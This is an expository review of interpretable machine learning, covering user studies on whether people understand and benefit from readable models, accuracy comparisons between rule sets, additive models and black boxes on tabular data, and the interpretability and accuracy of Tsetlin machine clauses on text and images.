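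The advantage of trees over linear models may depend on the task. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people either a decision tree or a logistic regression model that predicted the risk of a disease, and asked them whether a statement about the model was true, false or impossible to infer. When participants saw the model itself, only half correctly judged a statement that they could have checked against it, and the type of model made no significant difference. When they saw a plot of how two features affected the prediction, 85% answered correctly.

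The same people were poor at noticing what an explanation left out. For example, many took the plot as evidence that its two features were the most important, which it didn't show. Those who made such mistakes were more confident than those who avoided them. Xuan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bell and co-workers on public-policy problems. In that experiment, black-box models could be just as explainable as trees and linear models, possibly because the interpretable models gave people too much information.

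To follow a Tsetlin machine, a reader has to do both of the tasks that Slack and colleagues set, checking conditions as in a tree and adding up votes as on a worksheet. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no experiments that test readers on Tsetlin machine clauses. Developers instead base their claims of interpretability on the form of the clauses. Abeyrathna and colleagues cut the average clause for a set of sports articles from 44 literals to fewer than three, which they consider short enough for people to understand at a glance. *A Comparison Between Tsetlin Machines and Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which concerns product recommendations, interprets the model largely by counting how often features occur in clauses. A clause with three literals is surely easier to read than one with 44, but it is not known whether people can predict the vote of a few hundred such clauses.

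### Does following a model lead to better decisions?

A doctor or loan officer who can trace a model's prediction still has to decide whether to accept it. Researchers have tested whether interpretable models help people make that decision, but two of the three experiments below used linear models, so those two provide evidence about rules only by analogy.

*Are you sure?* (Burkart, Robert and Huber, 2020) reports an online experiment with 80 people. Participants estimated the final grades of five Portuguese school students on a scale from 0 to 20, received advice from a computer, and could then revise their estimates. One group got advice from a linear regression and saw which features raised or lowered the grade. The other three groups got advice from a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Of these three, one group saw no explanation, one saw the features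 that mattered most for the student in question, and one saw three typical students as examples.

Burkart and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it. The averages were 0.59 for the linear regression, 0.42 for the unexplained forest, and 0.56 and 0.55 for the explained forests. People gave the unexplained forest significantly less weight than the linear regression, so the headline finding that people didn't rely more on the interpretable model than on the black boxes is right only for the explained forests.

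The experiment can't show whether interpretability improved decisions, because the interpretable model was also the worse adviser. Its average error was 4.64 points, against 2.90 for the forest. People who used it ended up with an average error of 5.12, compared with 4.51 for the unexplained forest and less than 4 for the explained ones. They followed weaker advice about as closely as others followed better advice. (The black box, incidentally, was made entirely of decision trees. A forest is opaque because of how many trees it has.)

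*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same predictions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two or eight features, and people either saw its weights or didn't.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although all groups would have done better, on average, by accepting the predictions. Seeing all eight weights seemed to hurt, since the people who saw them were the worst at predicting the model's output in the first two experiments.

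The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected one of its mistakes less than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, over a million dollars in total for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and so priced it far too high. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

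In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that a display full of numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one. The harm therefore seems to come from where people direct their attention, and a simple warning can prevent it.

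Visible weights helped experts looking for flaws in the model, though not lay people pricing apartments, so this evidence is less damaging to interpretable models than it first appears. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the weights and noticed that the model overvalued bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Rules, too, could well help experts but not lay people, though the researchers caution that rule lists might give different results.

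van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, did use rules, in a study led by the Dutch research organisation TNO. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had diabetes and used a fictitious adviser that recommended a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. One group saw IF–THEN explanations, which gave the deciding factor and the threshold at which the advice would have changed. Another saw two similar past situations, one for each recommendation, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so this was not a test of learned rules, and no group used a neural network.

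In the first experiment, with 45 people, the rules helped participants name the factor behind a piece of advice, which the rules had already named. Neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the advice in new situations. People who had seen rules felt more strongly that they understood the adviser than people who had seen no explanation did, but across all participants this feeling was unrelated to how well they did.

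In the second experiment, with 45 other people, the adviser was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it recommended more insulin above 31 °C when the correct threshold was 26 °C. Participants could discover these errors during 18 practice cases with feedback. Those who saw rules followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanations (p = 0.049, after excluding one person who had mostly ignored the advice), and examples had a similar effect. Neither group made significantly more correct decisions than the group without explanations.

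The rule in the temperature example was short, readable and faithful to the adviser's reasoning, but it was wrong, and someone who didn't know the right threshold couldn't tell that by reading it. The study had about 15 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also showed people one rule at a time. Seeing the whole adviser might have helped them more, since it depended on six factors and would have fitted on an index card.

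### Rules as teachers

Another test of whether people understand a rule is whether they can use it to do the task themselves. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed this standard in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that what Michie called a "weak" learner only improves its own predictions, while a "strong" learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An "ultra-strong" learner teaches people to perform better than they would after studying the examples alone.

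Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran the first experiment that met this standard. Participants couldn't reliably work out a concept about relationships from examples, but when given a definition that a program had learned, they could apply it to new cases. How well they understood a definition depended on its complexity and on whether it used intermediate concepts without meaningful names.

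These rules used *first-order logic*, which is richer than the propositional logic in the other classifiers discussed here because it can refer to objects and the relations between them. In noughts and crosses, one such rule is "you can win now if there is a move after which you have three in a row". Propositional logic can't express "there is a move", so it needs a separate clause for every case, such as "X in the top left AND X in the top middle AND top right empty". There are eight winning lines and three possible gaps in each, which makes 24 clauses. A success with first-order rules therefore doesn't show that people would learn anything from the propositional version.

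Even first-order rules can do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players capture territories on islands. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. All participants practised on nine positions and found out which of two moves was right. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had derived from the rules.

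The main comparison involved 29 people in each group, all with middling scores beforehand:

- **Winning in one move.** The explanations made no difference.
- **Winning in two moves.** People with explanations did better than those without (p = 0.028).
- **Winning in three moves.** People with explanations got worse after receiving them (p = 0.005).

Under the two-move rule, the player looks for a move that creates two "pairs" and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. Counting pairs saves the player from thinking through the opponent's replies. The one-move rule has no such shortcut, since the player only has to make the winning move. The three-move rule contains shortcuts, but it has seven clauses when written out in full.

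Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". A rule doesn't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem unaided, and it does harm if it is too complex to learn. They measure complexity by the number of rule sets a learner would have to search. With the building blocks of this game, each extra clause multiplies that number by 32. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, they estimate that people recruited online could manage two clauses and students four. Someone who remembers only part of a seven-clause rule may play worse than someone who never saw it.

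The evidence for this theory is still thin. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because most people already knew the game. The researchers also estimated the limits from the same experiment they are supposed to explain. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) keeps the two conditions but still presents them as a conjecture.

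*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write the explanations. A program learned a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, which is to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the remaining possible faults in half. Some participants learned from examples alone, some from explanations written by language models, and some from concise explanations written by experts. All of them then chose tests to find faults in circuits, blockages in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

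The language models' explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples, even though three language models had rated this kind of explanation above the hand-made templates from earlier studies. Two of those three models had also written explanations used in the trial. The experts' concise explanations helped only people who had started with higher scores. The language models' explanations came from early-2025 systems such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models might write better ones. The trial also suggests that developers shouldn't let a language model judge whether explanations help people.

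## Accuracy on tabular data

Advocates of rules say that readable models lose little or no accuracy. This is most plausible for tabular data, records with named columns that already mean something to the people who use them. A lender's file, for example, might have a row for each applicant and columns for income, debt and past defaults.

Holte (1993) gave the idea early support with rules that use a single feature. To find such a rule, a program takes each feature in turn, predicts the most common class for each of its values, and keeps the feature that leads to the fewest errors. If the eight possible kinds of applicant in the loan example were equally common, "deny if past default, otherwise approve" would be right for seven of them, failing only for people with no past default, no job and high debt. Rudin and colleagues cite Holte for the claim that very simple models do surprisingly well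 on tabular data, and add that most learning algorithms reach similar accuracy there. However, a one-feature rule can also do well because a dataset is so easy that mediocre methods match good ones.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every model should learn from the same rows and predict the same held-out rows, over several splits of the data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 splits for tables with fewer than 2,500 rows and nine for larger ones, because chance affects results more on small tables. It keeps only 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, excluding duplicates, image data stored as tables, artificial tasks and very small tables, among others.

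Accuracy also depends on tuning the settings that most learning algorithms have, such as the maximum depth of a tree. Erickson and colleagues try 200 random combinations of settings for nearly every model, then rate the models with Elo scores, as in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about 10 times out of 11.

One of the models is LightGBM, a popular program for *boosted trees*. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) rates LightGBM on the same benchmark at 1362 after tuning and 1178 with default settings. Tuned LightGBM should therefore beat untuned LightGBM about three times out of four. A researcher who tunes a new method but runs the competing method with default settings can report a convincing win even when the new method is no better.

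The inventors of a model called IGANN found that it could outperform the explainable boosting machine (EBM). In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) often found the reverse. They blame the earlier study's settings, which prevented the EBM from combining features.

Rule-based models also need a stated limit on the number and length of their rules. Without one, a rule learner could match a large collection of trees by merging them into one tree too large for anyone to read. Billa and colleagues cap decision trees at six levels, which allows at most six conditions per prediction and 64 endpoints.

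The choice of score can also favour one kind of model. For problems with two classes, TabArena's score depends on how well a model ranks cases from least to most likely. A DNF formula can only sort cases into two groups, so it would do worse on this score than on plain accuracy.

### Rule sets beside forests and networks

RIPPER builds its rules one at a time. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) instead look for a whole DNF formula that makes few errors within a limit on its total size. There are too many possible clauses to list, so their program starts with a few and repeatedly adds clauses that would improve the solution, a technique called *column generation*.

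Qiao and colleagues compared a slightly modified version of this program with RIPPER, Bayesian Rule Sets, which selects from a pool of candidate rules, and their own rule network. They also trained a random forest and an ordinary six-layer neural network. The table shows accuracy in percent on four datasets, with the approximate number of rules in parentheses.

| Model | Telescope signals | Census incomes | Home-equity loans | House prices |
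|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule network | 84.4 (18) | 83.0 (6) | 69.7 (2) | within about 3 points of the neural network (12) |
| Column generation | 83.7 (24) | 82.7 (25) | 68.7 (1) | 83.9 (5) |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | 81.4 (10) | 79.4 (4) | 69.4 (4) | 83.0 (8) |
| RIPPER | 82.2 (27) | 81.7 (21) | 69.7 (12) | 82.5 (41) |
| Random forest | 86.5 | 82.6 | 70.3 | 88.7 |
| Neural network | 87.1 | 84.3 | 70.6 | 88.8 |

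On average, column generation was 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the neural network, with gaps between 1.7 and 4.9 points. RIPPER was 3.7 points less accurate on average, with gaps between 1.0 and 6.4. The rule network came closest, with gaps between 0.9 and about 3 points.

The rule sets came closest to the neural network's accuracy on the home-equity loans. Column generation was two points behind the neural network there and needed little more than one rule with two conditions. The standard errors on this dataset were between one and four points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Noise in the outcomes may partly explain why simple models do so well on such data. On the census data, the rule network and column generation matched the random forest but not the neural network.

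The rule sets were clearly less accurate on telescope signals and house prices. Both datasets are entirely numeric, but so is the home-equity loan dataset, so numeric features alone can't explain the gap. Perhaps the boundaries between the classes slope or curve, and a few rules can only approximate them with coarse steps.

The comparison probably understates the accuracy gaps. Qiao and colleagues tuned the rule learners on each dataset but seem to have left the forest and the network with mostly fixed settings. They also appear to have given every model the yes/no features, which would have removed the exact numbers from the network's input. And they didn't include boosted trees.

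Qiao and colleagues also put single decision trees at a disadvantage by letting them grow up to 100 levels deep. On the home-equity loans, the trees reached only 60.6% accuracy, nine percentage points below RIPPER. The researchers suspect that the trees had fitted chance patterns. Limiting the trees to six levels would probably have made them more accurate and easier to read.

Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, searched for the most accurate tree of a limited depth instead of growing one greedily. They also required models to treat groups, such as people of different races, about equally. At the same level of fairness, the best complex models were about 4.2 points more accurate than the trees, which is close to the larger gaps in the table.

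### Extra errors and conditions to check

A gap of one or two points sounds small, but it's easier to judge as a number of people. The census task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For 10,000 people, the results of Qiao and colleagues work out as follows:

| Model | Errors | Extra errors | Rules | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,567 | – | – | – |
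| Rule network | 1,703 | 136 | 6 | 80 |
| Column generation | 1,733 | 166 | 25 | 95 |
| RIPPER | 1,833 | 266 | 21 | 97 |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | 2,065 | 498 | 4 | 13 |

About 76% of the people in these data earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicts the lower bracket makes about 2,400 errors. The neural network avoids about 830 of these errors and the rule network about 700. The Bayesian rule set is by far the easiest to read, but it avoids only about 335, less than half as many as the neural network.

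The number of conditions a reader must check depends on the prediction. If a rule applies, it has 13 or 14 conditions in the rule network and about four in the column-generation model. If no rule applies, confirming this takes 6 to 80 checks for the rule network and 25 to 95 for the column-generation model.

Column generation would be the better choice for a lender who only has to justify refusals and whose rules describe refusals. It makes 30 more errors per 10,000 cases than the rule network, but the reason for each refusal has about four conditions instead of 13 or 14. An auditor who wants to read the whole model may or may not prefer the rule network's six long rules to column generation's 25 short ones. But the auditor reads the model only once, while the extra errors recur with every 10,000 people.

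Jo and colleagues propose a single measure for such comparisons, *decision complexity*, the smallest number of parameters a model needs for one prediction. For a neural network they count every connection, and the network Qiao and colleagues trained has roughly 10,000 connections between its hidden layers alone. For a decision tree they count every node, which overstates how many nodes a reader has to follow, since each prediction uses only one path.

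With a small rule model, readers can also see where the errors come from. The four-rule list that Proença and van Leeuwen learned for classifying animals gets 13 of the 101 animals in the dataset wrong, an accuracy of 87%. Eight of the 13 are bugs that it groups with other invertebrates, and four are errors between reptiles and amphibians, which share a rule. Adding a rule for bugs could therefore remove more than half of the errors. An accuracy figure for a neural network doesn't show where its errors come from, though someone could still look at which cases it gets wrong.

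### Additive models and averaged rules

Much of the recent evidence that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes comes from models without rules, such as *generalised additive models*. A generalised additive model has a separate curve for each feature, and it makes a prediction by adding up one value from each curve. A loan officer can look at the curve for debt and see where the risk starts to climb.

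Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is good evidence for additive models, but it doesn't apply to rules. In *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?* (2022), Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2024 study, passed over decision rules as too restrictive for complex effects.

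Rules and additive models are poorly suited to different kinds of data. A decision tree needs a staircase to approximate the boundary y = x, while an additive model needs only a rising line for y and a falling line for x. Two short clauses exactly describe the hallway light with two switches, but no sum of one curve per switch can, because the effect of each switch depends on the position of the other. The explainable boosting machine, one of the strongest additive models, handles such interactions by adding terms for pairs of features, which are harder to read than single curves.

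Billa and colleagues compared seven interpretable models on 79 classification datasets. The explainable boosting machine performed slightly better than the rest. The results for decision trees, logistic regression and most of the others overlapped too much to rank them clearly. The researchers could not use a dataset's size, class balance or similar properties to predict which model would perform best. On 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the boosting machine was clearly first and decision trees were in the bottom group.

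So for classification, a tree with at most six levels is only slightly less accurate than the best additive model. The study didn't test black boxes or rule sets, though, so it can't show how far the tree or the additive model is from the most accurate models. It also tested an algorithm that searches for the best small tree. The resulting trees were much smaller than ordinary trees and only slightly less accurate, but took roughly 100 times as long to train.

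Some models contain rules but combine them by addition. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) extracts the rules that occur most often in a random forest and averages their outputs. The paper's example uses seven rules, such as "if male then 19%, else 74%", to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model gives a randomly chosen victim a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen survivor 17% of the time, compared with 13% for a random forest that needs about 10,000 operations per prediction.

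Seven rules are easy to read, but a reader can still misjudge the model's prediction, which is their average. For a woman in first class who paid £30 and had no parents or children aboard, the most relevant rule gives women in first and second class a 95% chance of survival. The other six rules give her between 35% and 74%, and the average of all seven is 64%. Someone who quoted only the most relevant rule would overstate the model's prediction by 31 percentage points. This matters less for the error rates above, which depend only on the order in which the model ranks people.

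Bénard and colleagues wanted stable rules as much as accurate ones. Removing just 2% or 3% of the training data can considerably change a decision tree's structure, so a reader may learn a set of rules that would change when the tree is retrained on new data. When Bénard and colleagues retrained their model on different parts of the Titanic data, five or six of the seven rules stayed the same on average.

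The word "interpretable" covers other designs too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets it reached 82.88% accuracy, within 0.2% of the black-box model it was derived from. A user can see which past cases contributed to a prediction and how much. But a neural network still determines which cases are similar, and the weights don't show why.

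### The current leaders

Random forests and plain neural networks are no longer the strongest models to compare against. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that the best neural networks matched boosted trees when each model combined several tuned versions of itself. The top network had an Elo rating of 1569 and the explainable boosting machine had 1292, so the network should beat it about five times out of six. A model can lose this often by small margins, so the result doesn't contradict Kruschel and colleagues, but it suggests that the best black boxes have a real advantage over additive models.

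*Tabular foundation models* have since taken the lead. These are large neural networks that have already trained on many other tables. They take a new table as input, including the rows with known outcomes, and predict the missing outcomes without any further training. TabPFN-3.5, which the company Prior Labs released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters and can handle a million rows. On TabArena it has a rating of 1866, and a version that spends more computation on each table has 1910. The best conventional network has 1474 and LightGBM 1404 when each combines several tuned versions of itself. (Ratings depend on which models take part, so these numbers aren't comparable with those from 2025.)

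TabPFN-3.5 should therefore beat tuned boosted trees more than nine times out of ten. However, a tiny win affects an Elo rating as much as a large one. Prior Labs also reports *improvability*, the percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best model for each dataset. On classification tasks this is 8.9% for TabPFN-3.5 and 18.8% for the combined versions of LightGBM, which puts TabPFN's error roughly a tenth below LightGBM's. Even this measure can exaggerate the gap, because two of the datasets are almost perfectly solved and tiny differences in error on them become large percentages.

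Conventional models still do better on some kinds of table. On a second benchmark, BeyondArena, TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but tuned networks do better on very large tables. They also do better when a model must predict for a later period or for a group it has never seen, such as a new hospital, though TabPFN-3.5 matches them there on tables with up to 100,000 rows. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* recommends boosted trees for smaller tables with many categorical features, and for two-class problems with more than 44,000 rows. These recommendations come from a small decision tree that summarises another benchmark's results.

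Boosted trees also consist of rules, but each prediction adds up the outputs of all the trees, so no single rule determines it. Their accuracy, like that of random forests, is not evidence that readable rules are accurate.

Neither TabArena's original 16 models nor the longer list in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) includes a rule list, rule set or single decision tree, so the gap in accuracy between a readable rule set and the current leaders has to be estimated. If a current model made a tenth fewer errors on the census data than the neural network of Qiao and colleagues, it would make about 1,410 errors per 10,000 people, and the rule network's disadvantage would grow from 136 errors to about 290. The same improvement on the home-equity loans would widen the gap from 0.9 percentage points to almost four. But the simplest rules did nearly as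 well as the neural network on the loan data, so there may be little room for a better model to improve accuracy.

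## Accuracy on text and images, and the number of clauses it takes

Each column in a lender's file already has a name that a reader understands. A film review or a photograph has no columns, so anyone training a rule-based classifier on one must first create the yes/no features. The choice of features affects both how accurate the clauses can be and what a person can learn by reading them. The evidence here comes from Tsetlin machines, which their developers have tested widely on text and images.

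### Words as literals

The usual method for text makes one yes-or-no feature for each word in the vocabulary, indicating whether the document contains that word. Berge, Granmo and colleagues (2019), in *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization*, give the example "rash AND reaction AND penicillin" as evidence that a patient has an allergy. That clause is easy to read, but its literals leave out word order and how often each word occurs, and two words with the same meaning count as unrelated features.

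A literal can also mean something different from what it seems to mean. In a worked example by Berge and colleagues, training has produced the clause "reacts AND Voltaren", which refers to the painkiller Voltaren. The next patient has no allergy, but the text contains both words as well as "not", so Type II feedback adds the literal NOT "not". This makes sense for a single sentence, but the researchers classified patients by their entire health records, which averaged about 37,000 words. There, the literal means that "not" appears nowhere in the record, though a reader would probably take it to mean that nobody had denied the reaction.

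Single words aren't enough when a sentence contains two opinions. "The price is reasonable although the service is poor" is positive about the price and negative about the service. In *Human-Level Interpretable Learning for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Yadav, Jiao and colleagues replaced opinion words with the tokens "positive" and "negative" and added 12 features. These record whether such tokens come before or after the word of interest, and whether each part of the sentence has a positive or negative score in a sentiment dictionary. The literals are still readable, but they no longer distinguish "nice" from "excellent".

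### Pixels as literals

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, which makes 784 features and 1,568 literals. Thambawita and colleagues set a pixel to "yes" if its brightness is above 75 on a scale from 0 to 255. The literal "pixel 312 is dark" therefore has an exact meaning, which is that the fourth pixel in the twelfth row has a brightness of 75 or less. "NOT employed" means the same thing for every loan applicant, but a dark pixel 312 could be the gap inside a 0 or the margin beside a 1, so the literal on its own does not describe a shape. The same pixel might have been bright if the writer had put the digit slightly further to the left.

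A whole clause can still be readable as a picture. Granmo printed one for the digit 1 as a small grid, with a 1 for each pixel that had to be bright, a 0 for each that had to be dark, and a star for each that didn't matter. The 1s form a vertical line with 0s on either side. Granmo called such patterns relatively easy to interpret compared with a neural network, which is fair for this example, though the digit 1 is one of the simplest shapes.

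Colour photographs lose more information when converted to true-or-false inputs. Sharma and colleagues reduced each of a pixel's three colour values from eight bits to one, and they acknowledge that this can remove important information. Granmo and colleagues later gave their graph-based machine several encodings of each photograph, including one with eight levels per colour. It reached 70.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", while a machine with only the one-bit encoding reached 66.4%. Granmo and colleagues think the additional encodings probably explain the difference.

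### Clauses that slide across the image

A *convolutional clause* can handle digits whose position varies slightly between images. It describes a small patch, for example 10 × 10 pixels, and is true if the description fits anywhere in the image. A 28 × 28 image has 19 × 19 = 361 possible patch positions. The clause can also contain literals about the patch's location, such as "the patch starts in column 5 or later", so it can require a curved stroke in the right half of the image without fixing the exact spot.

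In the benchmarks by Thambawita and colleagues, convolutional clauses cut the errors on 10,000 test digits from about 185 to 89, with the same number of clauses. They are also easier to draw because each is a small template with a weight.

The logic is more complicated, though. A convolutional clause without location literals is 361 AND conditions joined by OR, one for each position, and the printed template doesn't show which position matched. Location literals also need decoding. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clause requires both "position 1 or later" and "position 4 or later", which makes the first requirement redundant.

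### Results

The table below also includes two attempts to improve on the standard method. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guide the choice of clauses, and *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (Hnilov, 2025) lets clauses match partially. The neural network results come from comparisons in the same group of papers.

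| Task | Study | Clauses | Tsetlin machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Granmo | 40,000 | 98.2% | 99.1% (Maxout) |
| Digits (MNIST) | Thambawita and colleagues | 2,000 per class | 99.1% | 99.1% (Maxout) |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | Thambawita and colleagues | 2,000 per class | 90.1% | 91.7% (AlexNet variant) |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | Hnilov | 20 per class | 93.2% | 91.7% (AlexNet variant) |
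| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Sharma and colleagues | 60,000 | 75.1% | 86.8% (Maxout) |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Sharma and colleagues | 60,000 | 45.2% | 59.5% (Maxout) |
| Celebrity faces, 7 attributes | Shende and colleagues | 25,000 | 86.5% | 88.8% (ResNet50) |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | Thambawita and colleagues | 10,000 per class | 88.3% | 95.4% (BERT-Large) |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | Hnilov | 1 per class | 90.2% | 95.4% (BERT-Large) |
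| Film reviews (IMDb) | Gao and colleagues | not given | 92.1% | 93.5% (BERT) |
| Phrases from film reviews (SST-2) | Gao and colleagues | not given | 85.2% | 94.0% (BERT) |
| Opinions about restaurants | Yadav and colleagues | 700 | 78.0% | 80.8% (TNet) |

Some of these figures are more favorable than others because of how they were chosen. Thambawita and colleagues fixed their settings in advance and measured accuracy after the last pass through the data. Hnilov's result for film reviews uses the highest test accuracy in each run, and the restaurant result is the best of several runs, which averaged 76.4%.

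The networks are also old, with Maxout dating from 2013 and BERT, a language network from Google, from 2018. Image networks have since passed 99% on CIFAR-10, so the Tsetlin machine trails by about 24 points there rather than 12. There is almost no gap on the digits, but that task is now too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones. The Tsetlin machine does worst at recognising objects in photographs and working out the tone of short phrases.

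Adding more clauses doesn't seem to improve accuracy much, at least for digits. Thambawita and colleagues varied the number per class from 1,000 to 64,000, and the accuracy of their convolutional machine stayed between 99.0% and 99.3%, as long as it updated its clauses at least once every 64 images. Since the range started at 1,000 per class, this doesn't show how few would be enough.

Sharma and colleagues improved accuracy by switching off a random selection of clauses during each pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10, switching off half of them raised accuracy from 69.3% to 75.1%. This doesn't reduce the number of clauses a person has to read, because all of them are active again in the finished model. When the researchers used fewer clauses instead, accuracy fell.

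### Clauses offered as explanations

Three of the text studies printed some of their clauses to show that people could understand the model.

Berge and colleagues used the records of 431 patients at a Norwegian hospital to predict which of them had allergies. Their machine, which had 500 clauses, did about as well as naive Bayes and logistic regression, two simple statistical methods, and better than the neural networks they tried, although with so few patients the results were unstable. The clauses included terms for allergy drugs such as Zyrtec, allergens such as pollen and grass, and symptoms such as itchy skin. The researchers judged the clauses medically informative and about as easy to understand as a decision tree trained on the same records.

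They also found mistakes. One clause contained "stiansand", a fragment of a city's name, and others contained the name of a hospital doctor. Neither has anything to do with allergies, and the researchers point out that a person could remove such words before using the model. This is an advantage over a neural network. A doctor wouldn't have to read all 500 clauses to find these words, because a program could list every word that occurs in them. But the doctor couldn't use the list to find a clause that combines sensible words in a misleading way.

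For film reviews, the same researchers needed 20,000 clauses and printed five of them. In one, "wonderful movie" together with "but then" is evidence of a negative review, a combination that a sum of separate word scores would miss. Five clauses are too few to tell whether the rest are as sensible.

Yadav and colleagues took the sentence "Looks nice, but has a horribly cheap feel" and picked at random one of the clauses that were true for it. Their machine rated the opinion about "looks" as positive. The clause required a positive word, located after "looks", and then:

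> NOT (words not in the sentence and aspect)

("Aspect" means the word of interest, here "looks".) This abbreviation leaves out most of the clause. It also can't be literally correct, because a clause's words are fixed, while the words missing from a sentence vary by sentence. If the clause excluded every other word in the vocabulary, it would match almost nothing except the sentence it is supposed to explain. If it excluded only some of them, the reader would need to know which.

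According to the researchers, the clauses contain so many negations because a single negated clause can cover reviews that praise different things. Suppose one review praises a laptop's excellent condition and another says that its battery life is better than that of other brands. Describing both by the words they contain takes two clauses, but "laptop AND NOT bad AND NOT worst AND NOT costly" covers both. This is efficient for the learner, but it explains a positive rating to the reader mainly by listing negative words that the review doesn't contain. The clause would also be true for a neutral sentence such as "this laptop is grey".

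In the most recent of the three studies, Gao and colleagues wanted to give the machine some knowledge of related words. They proceeded in four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o split each class into more specific reasons, such as "positive due to plot", and wrote 200 example sentences for each.
2. A Tsetlin machine without negations learned clauses from these sentences.
3. The words that this machine had included most firmly became extra features, which the researchers added to the real documents that matched its clauses.
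4. An ordinary Tsetlin machine learned from the expanded documents.

On short film-review phrases, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 85.2%. The final model makes predictions without the language model, and all of its literals are ordinary words.

However, those words may not be in the document. One review reads "A crazy ride with a twisted ending". The standard method discards "crazy" and "twisted" because they are rare, which leaves only "ride" and "ending", too little to classify the review. The new method adds "plot", "twist", "engaging", "storyline" and "writing", which makes the clause "plot AND twist AND ending" true, and the machine correctly rates the review as positive. Someone who reads this clause as an explanation will look for "plot" in the review and not find it. To learn why it was added, they would have to go back to the first machine's clauses and the sentences that GPT-4o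 wrote.

In a more worrying medical example, the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" gains the words "immune" and "suppression", and the clause "immune AND suppression" assigns it to the topic of immune evasion. Gao and colleagues count this as a corrected error, but the clause would also match a sentence reporting clear evidence of immunosuppression. The clause is short and readable, and it shows that the machine got the right answer without taking the word "no" into account.

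In all three studies, the researchers themselves chose the examples and judged whether the clauses made sense, and none of the studies reports a test with outside readers. Berge and colleagues were qualified to judge the medical content because their team included a doctor and a trained nurse. Yadav and colleagues call it well known that people find AND conditions particularly easy to evaluate, but that depends on the clauses being short, and theirs had too many negated words to print.

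### Fewer clauses that match partially

A single false literal makes an ordinary clause false, so a Tsetlin machine may need three nearly identical clauses to recognise a shirt with long sleeves, one with short sleeves and one that is slightly crooked. Hnilov argues that this is why Tsetlin machines need thousands of clauses, and replaces the strict test with one that allows partial matches.

The user sets a limit on how many literals may fail, say 50. A clause starts with 50 votes, or with one vote per literal if it has fewer than 50 literals. It loses a vote for each literal that is false, and it can't go below zero:

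| Literals in the clause | False literals | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |

A strict clause would cast no vote in any of these cases.

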